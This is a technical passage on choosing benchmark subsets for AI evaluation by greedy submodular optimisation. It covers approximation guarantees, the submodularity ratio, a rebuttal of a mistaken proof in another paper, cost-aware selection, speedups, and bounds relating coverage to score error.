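Benchmark 2 predicts arithmetic poorly because reading dominates its scores. Once benchmark 1 is available, the regression can subtract the reading part, and the remainder measures arithmetic perfectly. The gain from adding benchmark 2 grows from 1.90 to 2.53. In general it grows by $\rho^2(3\beta^2 - 2)$, which is positive whenever $\beta^2 > 2/3$.

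Facility location can't benefit from such combinations, because it counts only each benchmark's similarity to its single best representative. With squared correlations as similarities, selecting benchmark 1 also adds 1.90 to the objective on its own, but only 0.10 after benchmark 2.

### The submodularity ratio

The proof of the 1978 theorem uses submodularity in one place. The separate gains of the optimal items must add up to at least their joint gain. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, measured how badly an objective can fail this requirement and derived a weaker bound from it. Their *submodularity ratio* is the worst case of separate gains divided by joint gain:

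$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,S} \frac{\sum_{x \in S} \Delta_L(x)}{\Delta_L(S)}$$

Here $\Delta_L(S)$ is the rise in the objective from adding all of $S$ to $L$ at once, and $\Delta_L(x)$ is the rise from adding item $x$ alone. The minimum runs over every subset $L$ of the greedy selection $A_G$ and every set $S$ of at most $k$ items outside $L$. A submodular monotone objective has $\gamma = 1$. For other monotone objectives, each greedy pick closes at least $\gamma/k$ of the remaining gap to the optimum instead of $1/k$. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so greedy selection reaches at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the optimum.

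In the example with a budget of two, the worst case is the pair of benchmarks 1 and 2. Their separate gains of 1.90 and 2.17 add up to 4.07, but together they gain 4.70. This gives $\gamma = 4.07/4.70 = 0.87$ and guarantees greedy selection at least 58% of the optimum. Greedy selection actually reaches 98%. It starts with one of the arithmetic benchmarks (2.71) and adds benchmark 2, for a total of 4.61 against an optimum of 4.70.

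On four real score matrices, Smola found that 10% to 14% of the candidates' gains grew after a pick, so the effect is not limited to constructed examples. For a budget of two, $\gamma$ averaged between 0.71 and 0.91 depending on the matrix, which gives guarantees of 51% to 60%. The lowest guarantee on any one split of the data was 40%. A larger budget can lower $\gamma$ but not raise it, because the minimum is then taken over more combinations.

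The weaker guarantee is also less practical because an evaluator has to compute $\gamma$ for each matrix, and the number of combinations to check grows very quickly with the budget. By contrast, an evaluator knows the 63% guarantee for facility location before seeing any data.

### A mistaken claim of the full bound

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, claims the full $1 - 1/e$ bound for choosing benchmarks from a score matrix. (This is Jason Wang, an independent researcher, not the lead author of EffiEval.) The objective is

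$$f(T) = \frac{\text{tr}(P_T \Sigma)}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the benchmarks' correlation matrix and $P_T$ is the projection onto the space spanned by the "loading vectors" of the selected benchmarks. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This looks different from explained variance, but the definitions in the appendix make it the same function on another scale:

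1. The appendix writes $\Sigma = V \Lambda V^\top$ and takes the rows of $V\sqrt{\Lambda}$ as loading vectors. The dot product of two such vectors, $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$, is then the correlation of benchmarks $i$ and $j$, and every vector has length 1.
2. Projecting $\ell_j$ onto the selected vectors is the geometric form of regressing benchmark $j$ on the selected benchmarks. The squared length of the projection is $R^2(j \mid T)$.
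3. With both matrices in the same coordinates, $\text{tr}(P_T\Sigma)$ adds up these squared lengths over all benchmarks, and $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the number of benchmarks.

So $f$ is explained variance divided by the number of benchmarks, and the five-benchmark example applies to it. The gain from adding benchmark 1 grows from 0.38 to 0.51, so $f$ isn't submodular and the theorem is false as stated.

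The error in the first proof is the formula for the marginal gain. Wang sets the gain of adding benchmark $j$ equal to

$$\frac{\|P_{T^\perp} \ell_j\|^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $P_{T^\perp}$ projects onto everything orthogonal to the selected vectors. The numerator is the part of benchmark $j$'s own variance that the selection leaves unexplained. It does shrink as the selection grows, but it omits everything that $j$ contributes to predicting the *other* benchmarks. In a suite of 12, the formula would limit each benchmark's gain to 1/12. Two benchmarks could then cover at most 17% and seven at most 58%, but the experiments in the same paper report 58% for two and 90% for seven.

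A second proof, described as rigorous in the appendix, splits $f$ into a weighted sum over fixed vectors $v$. It relies on the claim that adding a benchmark always reduces the squared distance from $v$ to the spanned space by less when more benchmarks are already selected. A two-dimensional example refutes this. Let $v$ point north with length 1, let $\ell_1$ point east, and let $\ell_2$ point mostly east and slightly north, so that it reduces the squared distance by 0.1 on its own. Adding $\ell_1$ first reduces the squared distance by nothing, but adding it after $\ell_2$ reduces it by 0.9, because the two vectors together span the whole plane. Wang cites Das and Kempe's *Submodular meets Spectral* for a detailed proof, but they introduced the submodularity ratio because this kind of objective can fail to be submodular.

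The theorem also limits how many benchmarks greedy selection needs for a coverage target $\tau$. With $k$ benchmarks in the suite, the limit is

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(1/(1-\tau)\big)}{\ln\big(k/(k - d_{\text{eff}})\big)} \right\rceil$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is an estimate of how many independent directions the scores vary in. For Wang's main data, with 12 benchmarks and $d_{\text{eff}} = 4.80$, the formula gives five benchmarks for 90% coverage. Greedy selection took seven.

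Replacing $1 - 1/e$ with $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ would repair the approximation guarantee, since $f$ is monotone. Wang doesn't report $\gamma$ for these data.

### What the experiments show without the theorem

None of the experimental results depend on the proof. Wang used 12 benchmarks from two generations of the Open LLM Leaderboard and the 148 models in the top half by average score. The main result is that seven benchmarks are enough for 90% coverage. Four of them, MuSR, GSM8K, IFEval and MMLU, were among the seven picks in at least 97% of 500 resamples of the data. The other three picks varied between resamples.

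The 90% figure includes the seven selected benchmarks, each of which fully explains its own variance, so any seven of the 12 would reach at least 58%. Reaching 90% means that the seven explain on average 76% of the variance of the five that the evaluator skips, which is useful for many purposes but much less striking than 90%.

High coverage didn't lead to better rankings with seven benchmarks. Wang divided the models into four chronological groups and greedily selected seven benchmarks using the earliest group. On the latest group, the ranking by these seven agreed with the full ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.876. Random sets of seven averaged 0.887, with a standard deviation of 0.018. The greedy set kept eight of the top ten models, and the random sets kept 7.7 on average.

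Greedy selection did better with very few benchmarks. These are the results on all 148 models:

| Benchmarks selected | Tau, random (mean ± standard deviation) | Tau, greedy | Greedy minus random |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.529 ± 0.116 | 0.706 | +0.177 |
| 3 | 0.611 ± 0.093 | 0.667 | +0.056 |
| 4 | 0.669 ± 0.075 | 0.683 | +0.014 |
| 5 | 0.703 ± 0.065 | 0.737 | +0.034 |
| 7 | 0.785 ± 0.045 | 0.774 | -0.011 |

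With two benchmarks, the greedy set's ranking agreement is about one and a half standard deviations higher than that of a typical random pair. The advantage is small from three benchmarks on and disappears at seven, although the main text says that the method matches or beats random selection at every size. Adding the third benchmark lowered the agreement, although adding a benchmark cannot reduce coverage. In a test with 200 random sets of six benchmarks, the correlation between a set's coverage and its ranking agreement was 0.09, which is consistent with no relationship.

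### Mutual information, which falls back to zero

Engineers who place sensors in a building or a lake often choose the locations whose readings carry the most information about the rest. Applied to benchmarks with jointly Gaussian scores, this idea gives the *mutual information* between the selected set $A$ and the unselected set $\bar{A}$:

$$F_{MI}(A) = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{\det R_{AA} \,\det R_{\bar{A}\bar{A}}}{\det R}$$

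Mutual information between the selected and unselected scores is submodular but not monotone, so the 1978 proof fails in its first step. The mutual information is zero when no benchmarks are selected, and zero again when all of them are, because no unselected scores remain. With two benchmarks that have a correlation of 0.95, selecting one gives a value of 1.16 and selecting both gives 0.

A weaker bound still holds if adding a benchmark to a set of up to $2k$ benchmarks never lowers the objective by more than $\epsilon$. A 2008 result by Andreas Krause, Ajit Singh and Carlos Guestrin implies that greedy selection then reaches at least $(1 - 1/e)\,\text{OPT} - k\epsilon$. For five benchmarks, Smola found that $k\epsilon$ was at least 16% of the greedy value on the subjects of MMLU and at least 29% on MTEB, a collection of tests for text-embedding models. The bound therefore guarantees no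 more than about 54% of the optimum on MMLU and 49% on MTEB.

The randomized algorithm *Random Greedy* has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the data. At each step it picks at random from the $k$ candidates with the largest gains. The pool includes dummy items with zero gain, so a step may add nothing. The expected value of the selected set is at least $1/e$ of the optimum, about 37%, for every nonnegative submodular objective.

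Smola ran both algorithms and found no benefit from the guarantee. At five benchmarks, Random Greedy reached lower mutual information than plain greedy selection on all four main matrices. Its predictions were slightly worse on MMLU, where they explained 0.902 of the variance against 0.906, and not significantly different on the other three. Under plain greedy selection, mutual information rose with each of the first 15 picks in all 50 splits of each matrix, so the algorithm didn't run into the problem that Random Greedy protects against.

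### Entropy, where no pick has a positive gain

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the selected scores are jointly, so a high value means that the selected benchmarks duplicate each other very little. For Gaussian scores and a fixed budget, maximizing it is equivalent to maximizing

$$F_H(A) = \log \det R_{AA}$$

The gain of benchmark $j$ is $\log\big(1 - R^2(j \mid A)\big)$, the logarithm of the variance that the selection leaves unexplained in $j$. Wang's first proof incorrectly uses this unexplained variance as the gain in explained variance. The gains shrink as the selection grows, so entropy is submodular. But on a correlation matrix the unexplained variance is never above 1, so no gain is positive. The empty selection, with a value of zero, is therefore optimal among selections of *at most* $k$ benchmarks, and all benchmarks tie for the first pick.

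Adding a constant $\delta$ for every selected benchmark makes the gains positive and doesn't change which benchmarks greedy selection picks. The theorem applies to the shifted objective. Translated back, it guarantees

$$F_H(A_G) \geq \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) \text{OPT}_H - \frac{\delta k}{e}$$

where $\text{OPT}_H$ is the best value for exactly $k$ benchmarks. The constant has to be large enough to offset the most negative gain that can occur. If a few benchmarks predict another one so well that only 1% of its variance is left, $\delta$ must be at least 4.6, and for a budget of five the bound subtracts 8.5. The more redundant the benchmarks are, the weaker the guarantee becomes, and redundancy is the reason to select a subset in the first place.

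### Why information is the wrong target for prediction

Smola compares the objectives on an imaginary suite of seven benchmarks. Three are nearly identical chemistry tests. Two others have little to do with chemistry, a sixth is a slightly noisy average of those two, and the seventh correlates with none of the others.

Greedy selection with explained variance or facility location first picks a chemistry test, which predicts the other two, and then the average, which predicts both of its parts. With entropy, it can start with the same chemistry test but then picks the outlier, because the chemistry test predicts it worst. The outlier doesn't help an evaluator predict other scores. With mutual information, the first pick is the average, since the other benchmarks jointly predict it best, and the third is a second chemistry test.

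A similar case occurs in a matrix pooled from nine leaderboards, where mutual information usually selects the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto first. The estimated correlations imply that the other benchmarks jointly explain 95% of the variance in its scores. But Arena-Hard-Auto explains only 17% of the variance in the others. MMLU's astronomy questions, which the explained-variance objective usually selects first, explain 53%.

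### Seven selectors on 11 score matrices

In the main experiment, Smola tested the four objectives and three simpler baselines on 11 score matrices. The "Hub" baseline picks the benchmarks with the highest average correlation to all others and ignores redundancy. The "PCA" baseline picks the benchmarks that best span the main directions in which scores vary. The third baseline picks benchmarks at random.

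Each matrix was split 50 times into training models, about nine tenths of the total, and held-out models. The training models supplied the correlations and determined the selection. A linear prediction then filled in the unselected scores of the held-out models. The table shows the share of variance explained with five benchmarks, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the training average:

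| Score matrix | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Hub | PCA | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.875 | 0.907 | 0.890 |
| MTEB (56 tasks) | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.687 | 0.755 | 0.744 |
| Nine leaderboards (114 benchmarks) | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.481 | 0.483 | 0.563 |
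| BenchPress (49 benchmarks) | 0.053 | -0.085 | -0.059 | -0.300 | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.120 |

Over all 11 matrices and budgets of three, five and ten, there were 32 comparisons between facility location and each alternative:

| Alternative | Facility location significantly better | No significant difference | Facility location significantly worse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Explained variance | 0 | 26 | 6 |
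| Mutual information | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Entropy | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Hub | 22 | 10 | 0 |
| PCA | 17 | 15 | 0 |
| Random | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Explained variance has the weaker guarantee but did as well as or slightly better than facility location. Its six significant wins were all on matrices with few or no missing scores, and the largest margin was 0.005. The counts overstate the independent evidence because some matrices overlap (three include the subjects of MMLU) and the significance tests don't correct for the number of comparisons.

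An earlier version of the paper recommended mutual information, which seemed to beat entropy for small budgets. The apparent advantage came from the tie at entropy's first step, where rounding errors had decided which benchmark entropy picked. It disappeared once Smola broke the tie in favor of the benchmark with the highest explained variance, and the current version withdraws the recommendation.

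The choice of objective made no measurable difference on BenchPress, which collects scores for 83 models from papers and company reports. No selector was significantly better than random selection at any budget. Two thirds of the BenchPress entries are missing, so many of the correlations are estimated from very few models. Those estimates implied that the five benchmarks chosen for explained variance would account for 76% of the variance in the other scores, but on held-out models the predictions were worse than guessing the average. For MMLU, the same forecast was 0.921 and the actual value was 0.920.

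All the guarantees apply to the objective computed from the estimated correlations, so they also hold on BenchPress, but they are of no use there. A simpler estimate of the correlations raised facility location on BenchPress from 0.053 to 0.291, a larger change than any switch of objective produced with five benchmarks on the other three matrices. It also raised random selection to 0.230, and the difference between facility location and random selection was still not significant.

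## Question costs, running time and tighter bounds for a given pool

After a greedy run, an evaluator can often use the gains in that particular pool to prove a much better bound than the worst-case 63%.

### A bound from the remaining gains

For any selection $S$,

$$\text{OPT} \;\leq\; f(S) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \delta_j$$

where $\delta_1 \geq \delta_2 \geq \dots$ are the gains that the unselected questions would still add to $S$, largest first. This follows from the first three steps of the 1978 proof, because the $k$ largest gains add up to at least as much as the gains of the $k$ optimal questions.

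In the four-question example, greedy selection picked G and A and covered 8 behaviors. Adding B would cover 2 more and adding G′ would cover none, so OPT is at most 8 + 2 = 10. The selection therefore achieves at least 80% of the optimum, while the general formula for a budget of two guarantees only 75%.

The bound holds for any selection, including one made by hand, so an evaluator can compute it after every greedy pick and keep the lowest result. In the example, it is 6 + 6 = 12 before the first pick and 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 after G. After a greedy run, no remaining gain is larger than the last pick's gain, so the sum is at most $f(S)$ and the certificate is at least 50%. If the certificate is below 63%, the theorem gives the better bound.

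Redundant pools make the bound loose. If 100 unselected questions would each add the same five neurons and the budget is 100, the sum of their gains is 500, though only five neurons are left to cover. *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization* (Balkanski, Qian and Singer, 2021) avoids most of this double counting. In the simplest version of its method, each uncovered neuron gets a weight of $1/m$, where $m$ is the largest gain of any question that covers it. The neurons that one question adds then have a total weight of at most 1, so $k$ questions can only add neurons with a total weight of at most $k$. Counting neurons from the lightest upwards until the total would exceed $k$ gives an upper bound on the remaining gain. In the example, each of the five neurons has a weight of 1/5, and the bound adds 5 instead of 500.

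Balkanski and colleagues applied a refined version to eight problems, such as choosing users of a social network who reach the most others. It certified that greedy selection almost always reached more than 85% of the optimum, and often more than 95%. Greedy selection did even better than certified on two coverage problems with about 1,000 items each, for which an exact solver found the true optimum. It reached more than 99% of the optimum in one and 95% to 98% in the other. An evaluator with a pool of that size might try an exact solver first, although it is not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

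Chakrabarty and Cote (2023), in *A Primal-Dual Analysis of Monotone Submodular Maximization*, designed an algorithm that returns both a selection and a certificate, which is an upper bound on the optimum. The algorithm has the same $1 - 1/e$ guarantee as greedy selection.

None of these experiments involved AI benchmarks, but Smola directly checked four of the score matrices by searching every possible set of three benchmarks for the best one. Facility location averaged at least 98.8% of the optimum on every matrix over the 50 splits, and its worst single split was 96.1%. Explained variance averaged at least 97.7%. The largest matrix has 114 benchmarks, which form about 240,000 sets of three but almost 70 trillion sets of ten, too many to check.

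### Selections that cover everything in the pool

If no unselected question would add coverage, the remaining gains sum to zero and the selection is optimal. This can happen well before the budget runs out.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, give an example from grading. They used a language model to propose criteria for assessing due-diligence work on company mergers, then checked how many of the criteria in an expert's rubric the proposals covered. The proposals are the items and the expert's criteria are the elements. The four test tasks had between 336 and 478 proposals each, and between 58 and 73 expert criteria. This table shows the share of expert criteria covered, averaged over the tasks:

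| Proposals selected | Greedy selection | Ranking without the expert rubric |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.445 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.662 | 0.144 |
| 30 | 0.816 | 0.243 |
| 60 | 0.876 | 0.349 |
| 200 | 0.876 | 0.722 |

All the proposals together cover 0.876. Greedy selection reaches that coverage with 60 proposals, so no selection of any size from these pools can do better. For smaller budgets, dividing greedy selection's coverage by 0.876 gives a lower bound on its share of the best possible coverage. At 30 proposals this bound is 0.816/0.876, or 93%. At 10 proposals it is only 51%, which is weaker than the theorem's 65%.

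"Optimal" here depends on the labels. A language model of the same type as the generator decided which proposals matched which criteria, and no human checked its decisions. Greedy selection also had access to the expert's rubric, which a system that writes rubrics for new tasks would not have. Karkehabadi and colleagues use greedy selection only to measure how much coverage their own ranking misses. That ranking scores every proposal by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbors, so requirements that the model proposed many times come first, often as near-duplicates. Some of the gap comes from this repetition and some from not knowing what the expert wanted, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

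### Why low overlap improves the guarantee

If the questions in a pool didn't overlap at all, greedy selection would simply take the largest ones and be optimal. *Curvature* measures how far a pool is from this ideal:

$$c = 1 - \min_{i \in V} \frac{f(V) - f(V \setminus \{i\})}{f(\{i\})}$$

The fraction compares what question $i$ adds to all the other questions with what it covers alone. For plain coverage, it is the share of the question's elements that no other question covers. Michele Conforti and Gérard Cornuéjols proved in 1984 that greedy selection reaches at least

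$$\frac{1 - e^{-c}}{c}$$

of the optimum. With $c = 1$ this is the familiar 63%. It rises to 79% for $c = 0.5$ and 91% for $c = 0.2$, where every question has at least four fifths of its elements to itself.

Benchmarks rarely look like that. A single duplicated question makes $c$ equal to 1 and removes the improvement, because it adds nothing to the rest of the pool. In the four-question example, G has this effect even without its duplicate, because A and B already cover everything in G. Facility location has a similar problem. A question added last gains at most 1, since it can only improve its own representation, but the same question selected first from a large pool may gain thousands, which puts the curvature above 0.999.

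Balkanski and colleagues also found that curvature gives a weak bound on most of their data. It is practical to compute for large pools when the objective is submodular, although they describe it as requiring too much computation. A question's gain never grows as other questions are added, so it is smallest when all the others are already selected, and the formula above needs only two evaluations per question. The gains remaining after a run are usually much more informative than curvature.

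### Choosing questions with different costs

The analysis so far assumes that all questions cost the same to run. In practice, a question about a long document costs more than a one-line arithmetic problem, and a task for an agent may cost more than either. When costs differ, the budget is a total cost $C$, and the obvious rule is to pick the question with the largest gain per unit of cost among those that fit in the remaining budget.

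This rule can fail badly. Suppose the budget is 100, one question costs 1 and covers 2 elements, and another costs 100 and covers 100. The first has a ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of 1, so the rule picks the first. The remaining budget of 99 is too small for the second, and the final coverage is 2 elements instead of 100. Stanford SNAP's *Outbreak Detection in Networks* uses a similar example to show that the loss has no limit. Ignoring costs can be just as bad, because a question that costs 100 and covers 100 elements would then be picked ahead of a hundred questions that cost 1 and cover 99 each.

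The standard repair is to compare the result of the ratio rule with the best single affordable item and keep the better of the two. This guarantees half of $1 - 1/e$, about 32% of the optimum, for the following reasons:

1. Until the ratio rule first has to reject an optimal item for lack of money, every pick with cost $\kappa$ closes at least a share $\kappa / C$ of the gap to the optimum.
2. If the rule could also take that rejected item, the total cost would exceed $C$, and the value would be at least $1 - 1/e$ of the optimum.
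3. That value is at most the value of the picks so far plus the value of the rejected item alone. One of the two must therefore be worth at least half of it.

A better proof could raise the 32% guarantee, but not beyond 46.2%, because *Practical Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (2020) gives an example of a pool where the repaired rule does no better than that.

Samir Khuller, Anna Moss and Joseph Naor restored the full factor for coverage in 1999. Their algorithm starts from every set of three items that fits the budget, completes each one with the ratio rule, and compares the results with all smaller sets within the budget. The best of these selections reaches at least $1 - 1/e$ of the optimum. Trying every starting set is practical for the 57 subjects of MMLU, which have at most 29,260, but a pool of 60,000 questions has up to 36 trillion.

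Large pools of questions rarely need this. If no item costs more than a share $d$ of the budget, the ratio rule spends at least $1 - d$ of the budget before it has to reject an optimal item. By then it has reached at least $1 - e^{-(1-d)}$ of the optimum. If every question costs at most 1% of the budget, that is 62.8%, almost the full guarantee. The trap matters when a few items can use up the whole budget, as whole benchmarks and long agent tasks often can.

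### What costs changed on MMLU

Smola tested the repaired rule on the subjects of MMLU, which have between 100 and 1,534 questions each. A budget of 1% of all 14,042 questions is 140 questions, enough for only one of the smallest subjects. The best single subject is then the best possible selection, so the repaired rule is optimal for its objective. The subject it chose explained 83.6% of the variance in the other scores of held-out models, compared with 70.7% for a random subject within the budget and 37.3% for facility location that ignored subject size.

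The cost-blind version did much worse than chance because it ranked the subjects as if each cost the same and then took the first that fit the budget. Its five highest-ranked subjects were professional psychology, miscellaneous, elementary mathematics, college mathematics and abstract algebra. Only the last two are small enough for this budget, and they ranked high because the other picks represented them worst. The evaluator was therefore left with a subject that complements others that didn't fit the budget.

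At larger budgets, choosing the lowest-cost subjects first worked about as well as the repaired rule. It was slightly better at three of the seven budgets and slightly worse at the other four, always by less than 0.01 in explained variance. On MTEB, the collection of text-embedding tasks, considering costs made no significant difference at any budget. Smola also added a fixed setup cost for every benchmark, which makes a large collection of tiny benchmarks less attractive. Choosing the lowest-cost benchmarks first then fell behind by as much as 0.19 on MTEB.

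The number of questions can also be a poor measure of cost. Smola compared question counts with the number of tokens processed on three suites from HELM, a public evaluation project. The rank correlation was 0.83 on one suite, but 0.33 and 0.14 on the others. When the budget was measured in tokens, selecting by token cost usually helped, though not at every budget.

### Stopping at a coverage target

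Stopping at a fixed share of coverage is a set cover problem, so the factor $1 - 1/e$ doesn't limit how many questions the evaluator will need. In 1982 Laurence Wolsey proved a bound that does. If the objective counts elements and the largest question covers $m$ of them, greedy selection needs at most

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}$$

times as many questions as the smallest selection that reaches the target. The sum depends on the largest question and not on the universe, which makes it a stronger bound than the one for set cover given earlier. For EffiEval's 80% target, where no question covers more than 448 neurons, the factor is 6.7. If its procedure is plain greedy selection, then no selection of fewer than 312 questions could have replaced the 2,082 it needed on MMLU.

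The remaining gains can narrow this range. If they show that no set of 500 questions reaches the target, the smallest set that does has at least 501.

For facility location, whose values aren't whole numbers, the last part of a target can take many questions to reach. Let $k^*$ be the smallest number of questions that reaches a target $T$, and let $g$ be the amount still missing just before the last greedy pick. By the gap argument, greedy selection needs at most $1 + k^* \ln(T/g)$ questions. This bound grows as $g$ shrinks, so an evaluator who stops at 99% of the target may avoid many picks that each add almost nothing.

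Wolsey's factor also applies to the total cost if greedy selection picks by gain per unit of cost. The problem in the previous example mostly disappears because there is no budget. With a target of 100 elements, greedy selection still picks the small item first but can then add the large one, for a total cost of 101 instead of 100.

### Lazy evaluation

For a pool of 60,000 questions and a budget of 100, plain greedy selection needs almost 6 million gain computations. Michel Minoux showed in 1978 how to skip most of them without changing the result. Because gains never grow, a question's old gain is an upper bound on its current one:

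1. Compute every gain once, sort the questions by gain and select the first.
2. Recompute the gain of the question that is now at the top of the list, and move it down to its new place.
3. If it is still at the top, select it. Otherwise, repeat step 2 with the new leader.

Suppose the highest old gains are 90, 70 and 40. The algorithm recomputes the first question's gain and gets 60, which is below 70, so it recomputes the second question's gain and gets 65. No other question can gain more than 60, so the algorithm selects the second question after two computations instead of tens of thousands.

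The number of gains the algorithm has to recompute depends on the pool. In the best case, every pick after the first needs one new computation, for a total of 60,099. In the worst case, the algorithm recomputes every gain, as in the four-question example, where G overlaps with all the others. *Scaling Submodular Optimization Approaches for Control Applications in Networked Systems* (2018) gives the same range, from about $n$ to about $nk$ computations for a pool of $n$. At the end, the old gains can also be used to bound OPT without recomputing any. The sum of the $k$ largest values left on the list is at least the sum of the $k$ largest true gains, so the upper bound is still valid, though looser.

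Lazy evaluation requires a submodular objective. If the objective is explained variance, a candidate's gain can rise after another question is picked, so the algorithm might skip the best candidate because its previously computed gain was low.

### Sampling the candidates

*Stochastic greedy* goes further and looks at only a random sample of the pool before each pick. Mirzasoleiman, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2014), in *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy*, set the sample size to

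$$s = \frac{n}{k} \ln \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the user chooses. The algorithm adds the question with the largest gain in the sample, then draws a new sample.

At the first pick, the sample misses all $k$ optimal questions with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If it contains one, that question is equally likely to be any of the $k$, so on average it closes at least $1/k$ of the gap to the optimum. The best question in the sample gains at least as much. With a small correction for optimal questions already selected, every pick closes at least $(1-\varepsilon)/k$ of the gap on average, so the expected coverage after the whole run is at least $1 - e^{-(1-\varepsilon)}$ of the optimum. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues give the simpler, slightly weaker bound $1 - 1/e - \varepsilon$.

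The following table gives the approximate number of gain computations for a pool of 60,000 questions:

| Method | Budget 100 | Budget 1,000 | Guaranteed share of OPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain greedy | 6.0 million | 59.5 million | 0.632 |
| Lazy greedy, best case | 60,099 | 60,999 | 0.632 |
| Stochastic greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 276,000 | 276,000 | 0.628 on average |
| Stochastic greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 138,000 | 138,000 | 0.593 on average |

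With a larger budget, stochastic greedy makes more picks but draws a smaller sample for each, so the total number of evaluations stays the same. In experiments by Mirzasoleiman and colleagues, on tasks such as choosing representative images from 10,000, its selections were practically as good as those of lazy greedy and took much less computation.

Whether an evaluator needs these speedups depends on the objective. With EffiEval's neuron sets, each gain computation checks at most 448 neurons, so even plain greedy selection needs fewer than 3 billion simple checks to choose 100 questions from 60,000. An ordinary computer can do that quickly, in far less time than the indicator model takes to answer all 60,000 questions. Facility location with a full similarity table needs many more operations because each gain is a sum over all 60,000 questions. Plain greedy selection would need about 360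 billion operations, and lazy evaluation at least 3.6 billion. Setting most similarities to zero, as Yao and colleagues do, also reduces the number of operations.

Random sampling has two disadvantages for a benchmark. Different runs select different questions, so an evaluator has to publish the selected list or the random seed. The first part of a long run also has a weaker guarantee than a separate run for that many questions, because a shorter run needs larger samples for the same $\varepsilon$. If a run for 100 questions uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$, its first 50 questions have only the guarantee for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With plain or lazy greedy, the first $k$ questions have the full guarantee for every $k$.

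## What coverage implies for scores and rankings

A selection can cover everything in the pool and still rank two models in the opposite order from the full benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has ten questions, of which eight test arithmetic, one tests spelling and one tests geography. Model X answers only the arithmetic questions correctly and scores 80%. Model Y answers only the other two correctly and scores 20%. With a budget of three questions, choosing one per skill covers all three skills, but X then scores 33% and Y scores 67%.

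A better selection algorithm wouldn't help, because no selection has higher coverage. The reversal occurs because the plain average gives arithmetic a third of the total weight instead of four fifths.

### Weighting each question by what it represents

The usual correction is to weight each selected question by the number of questions it represents. Let $y_j$ be a model's score on question $j$, and let $r(j)$ be the selected question most similar to $j$. If selected question $i$ represents $n_i$ of the $n$ questions in the pool, the weighted estimate is

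$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n}\, y_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \in V} y_{r(j)}$$

The arithmetic question now has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, which restores the scores of 80% for X and 20% for Y. Facility location provides the assignment $r(j)$ automatically, but with neuron coverage a question can share neurons with several selected questions, so the evaluator needs an additional rule to choose one.

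An evaluator may still want the unweighted score. The benchmark may have eight arithmetic questions only because they are easy to write. An evaluator who wants to know how many of the three skills a model has would then prefer 33% and 67%. But these numbers measure something different from the benchmark score, so reporting them as estimates of it would be misleading.

Weighting also makes the estimate depend heavily on a few answers. Suppose X misses one arithmetic question, so its true score is 70%, and that question is the one selected. The weighted estimate for X is then 0%, and Y is ahead again. Weighting works only if a model's result on the selected question predicts well how it does on the questions that one represents.

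### A bound on the score error

This condition leads to a real link between coverage and scores. Assume that all similarities lie between 0 and 1, and that a model's scores on any two questions differ by at most $L$ times their dissimilarity:

$$|y_i - y_j| \leq L\,(1 - s_{ij})$$

The error of the weighted estimate then has a simple limit:

1. The estimate replaces each $y_j$ with $y_{r(j)}$, so its error is at most the average of $|y_j - y_{r(j)}|$ over the pool.
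2. By assumption, each of these differences is at most $L(1 - s_{r(j)j})$.
3. The similarities $s_{r(j)j}$ add up to the facility location value $f(S)$, because $r(j)$ is the most similar selected question. Hence

$$|\hat{y} - \bar{y}| \leq L\left(1 - \frac{f(S)}{n}\right)$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the score on the full pool. In the earlier facility location example, B and D had a coverage of 3.4 out of 4. B represents three questions and D only itself, so the estimate is $0.75\,y_B + 0.25\,y_D$, and its error is at most $0.15L$.

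The bound also guarantees the order of two models, but only if their true scores differ by more than twice the bound, because one estimate may be too high and the other too low. In practice, the errors often go in the same direction, which is how EffiEval could rank models better than random questions did on GSM8K despite a larger score error.

The assumption is very demanding for questions scored only as right or wrong. If a model answers one of two questions correctly and misses the other, their scores differ by 1, so a similarity of 0.95 between them requires $L$ to be at least 20. With $L = 20$, even 95% coverage gives a bound of $20 \times 0.05 = 1$, which is too loose to rule anything out.

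A more realistic assumption is that, across many models, the share that get exactly one of two questions right is at most $L(1 - s_{ij})$. The same derivation then limits the average error over those models. In Kjorvezir and colleagues' GPQA data, the subset left out 330 of 446 questions, and a model's results on a discarded question and its nearest retained neighbor differed 41.8% of the time. With these measured rates in place of $L(1 - s_{ij})$, the average error of the weighted estimate could be as high as 31 points. Even the plain average of the subset was off by only 4.8 points. The bound counts every mismatch in full, but many mismatches cancel in an average because the representative is sometimes the easier question and sometimes the harder one.

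### Why 63% of the best coverage can mean eight times the error

The error bound depends on the missing coverage, which the $1 - 1/e$ guarantee limits only weakly. Suppose the best subset covers $0.95n$, so its error is at most $0.05L$. The greedy subset is guaranteed to cover only $0.632 \times 0.95 = 0.60$ of $n$, which raises the error bound to $0.40L$. A selection with 63% of the optimal coverage can therefore have eight times the optimal error bound. This ratio grows as the best subset's coverage increases. If the best subset covered everything, its error bound would be zero, while the bound guaranteed for the greedy subset would still be $0.37L$.

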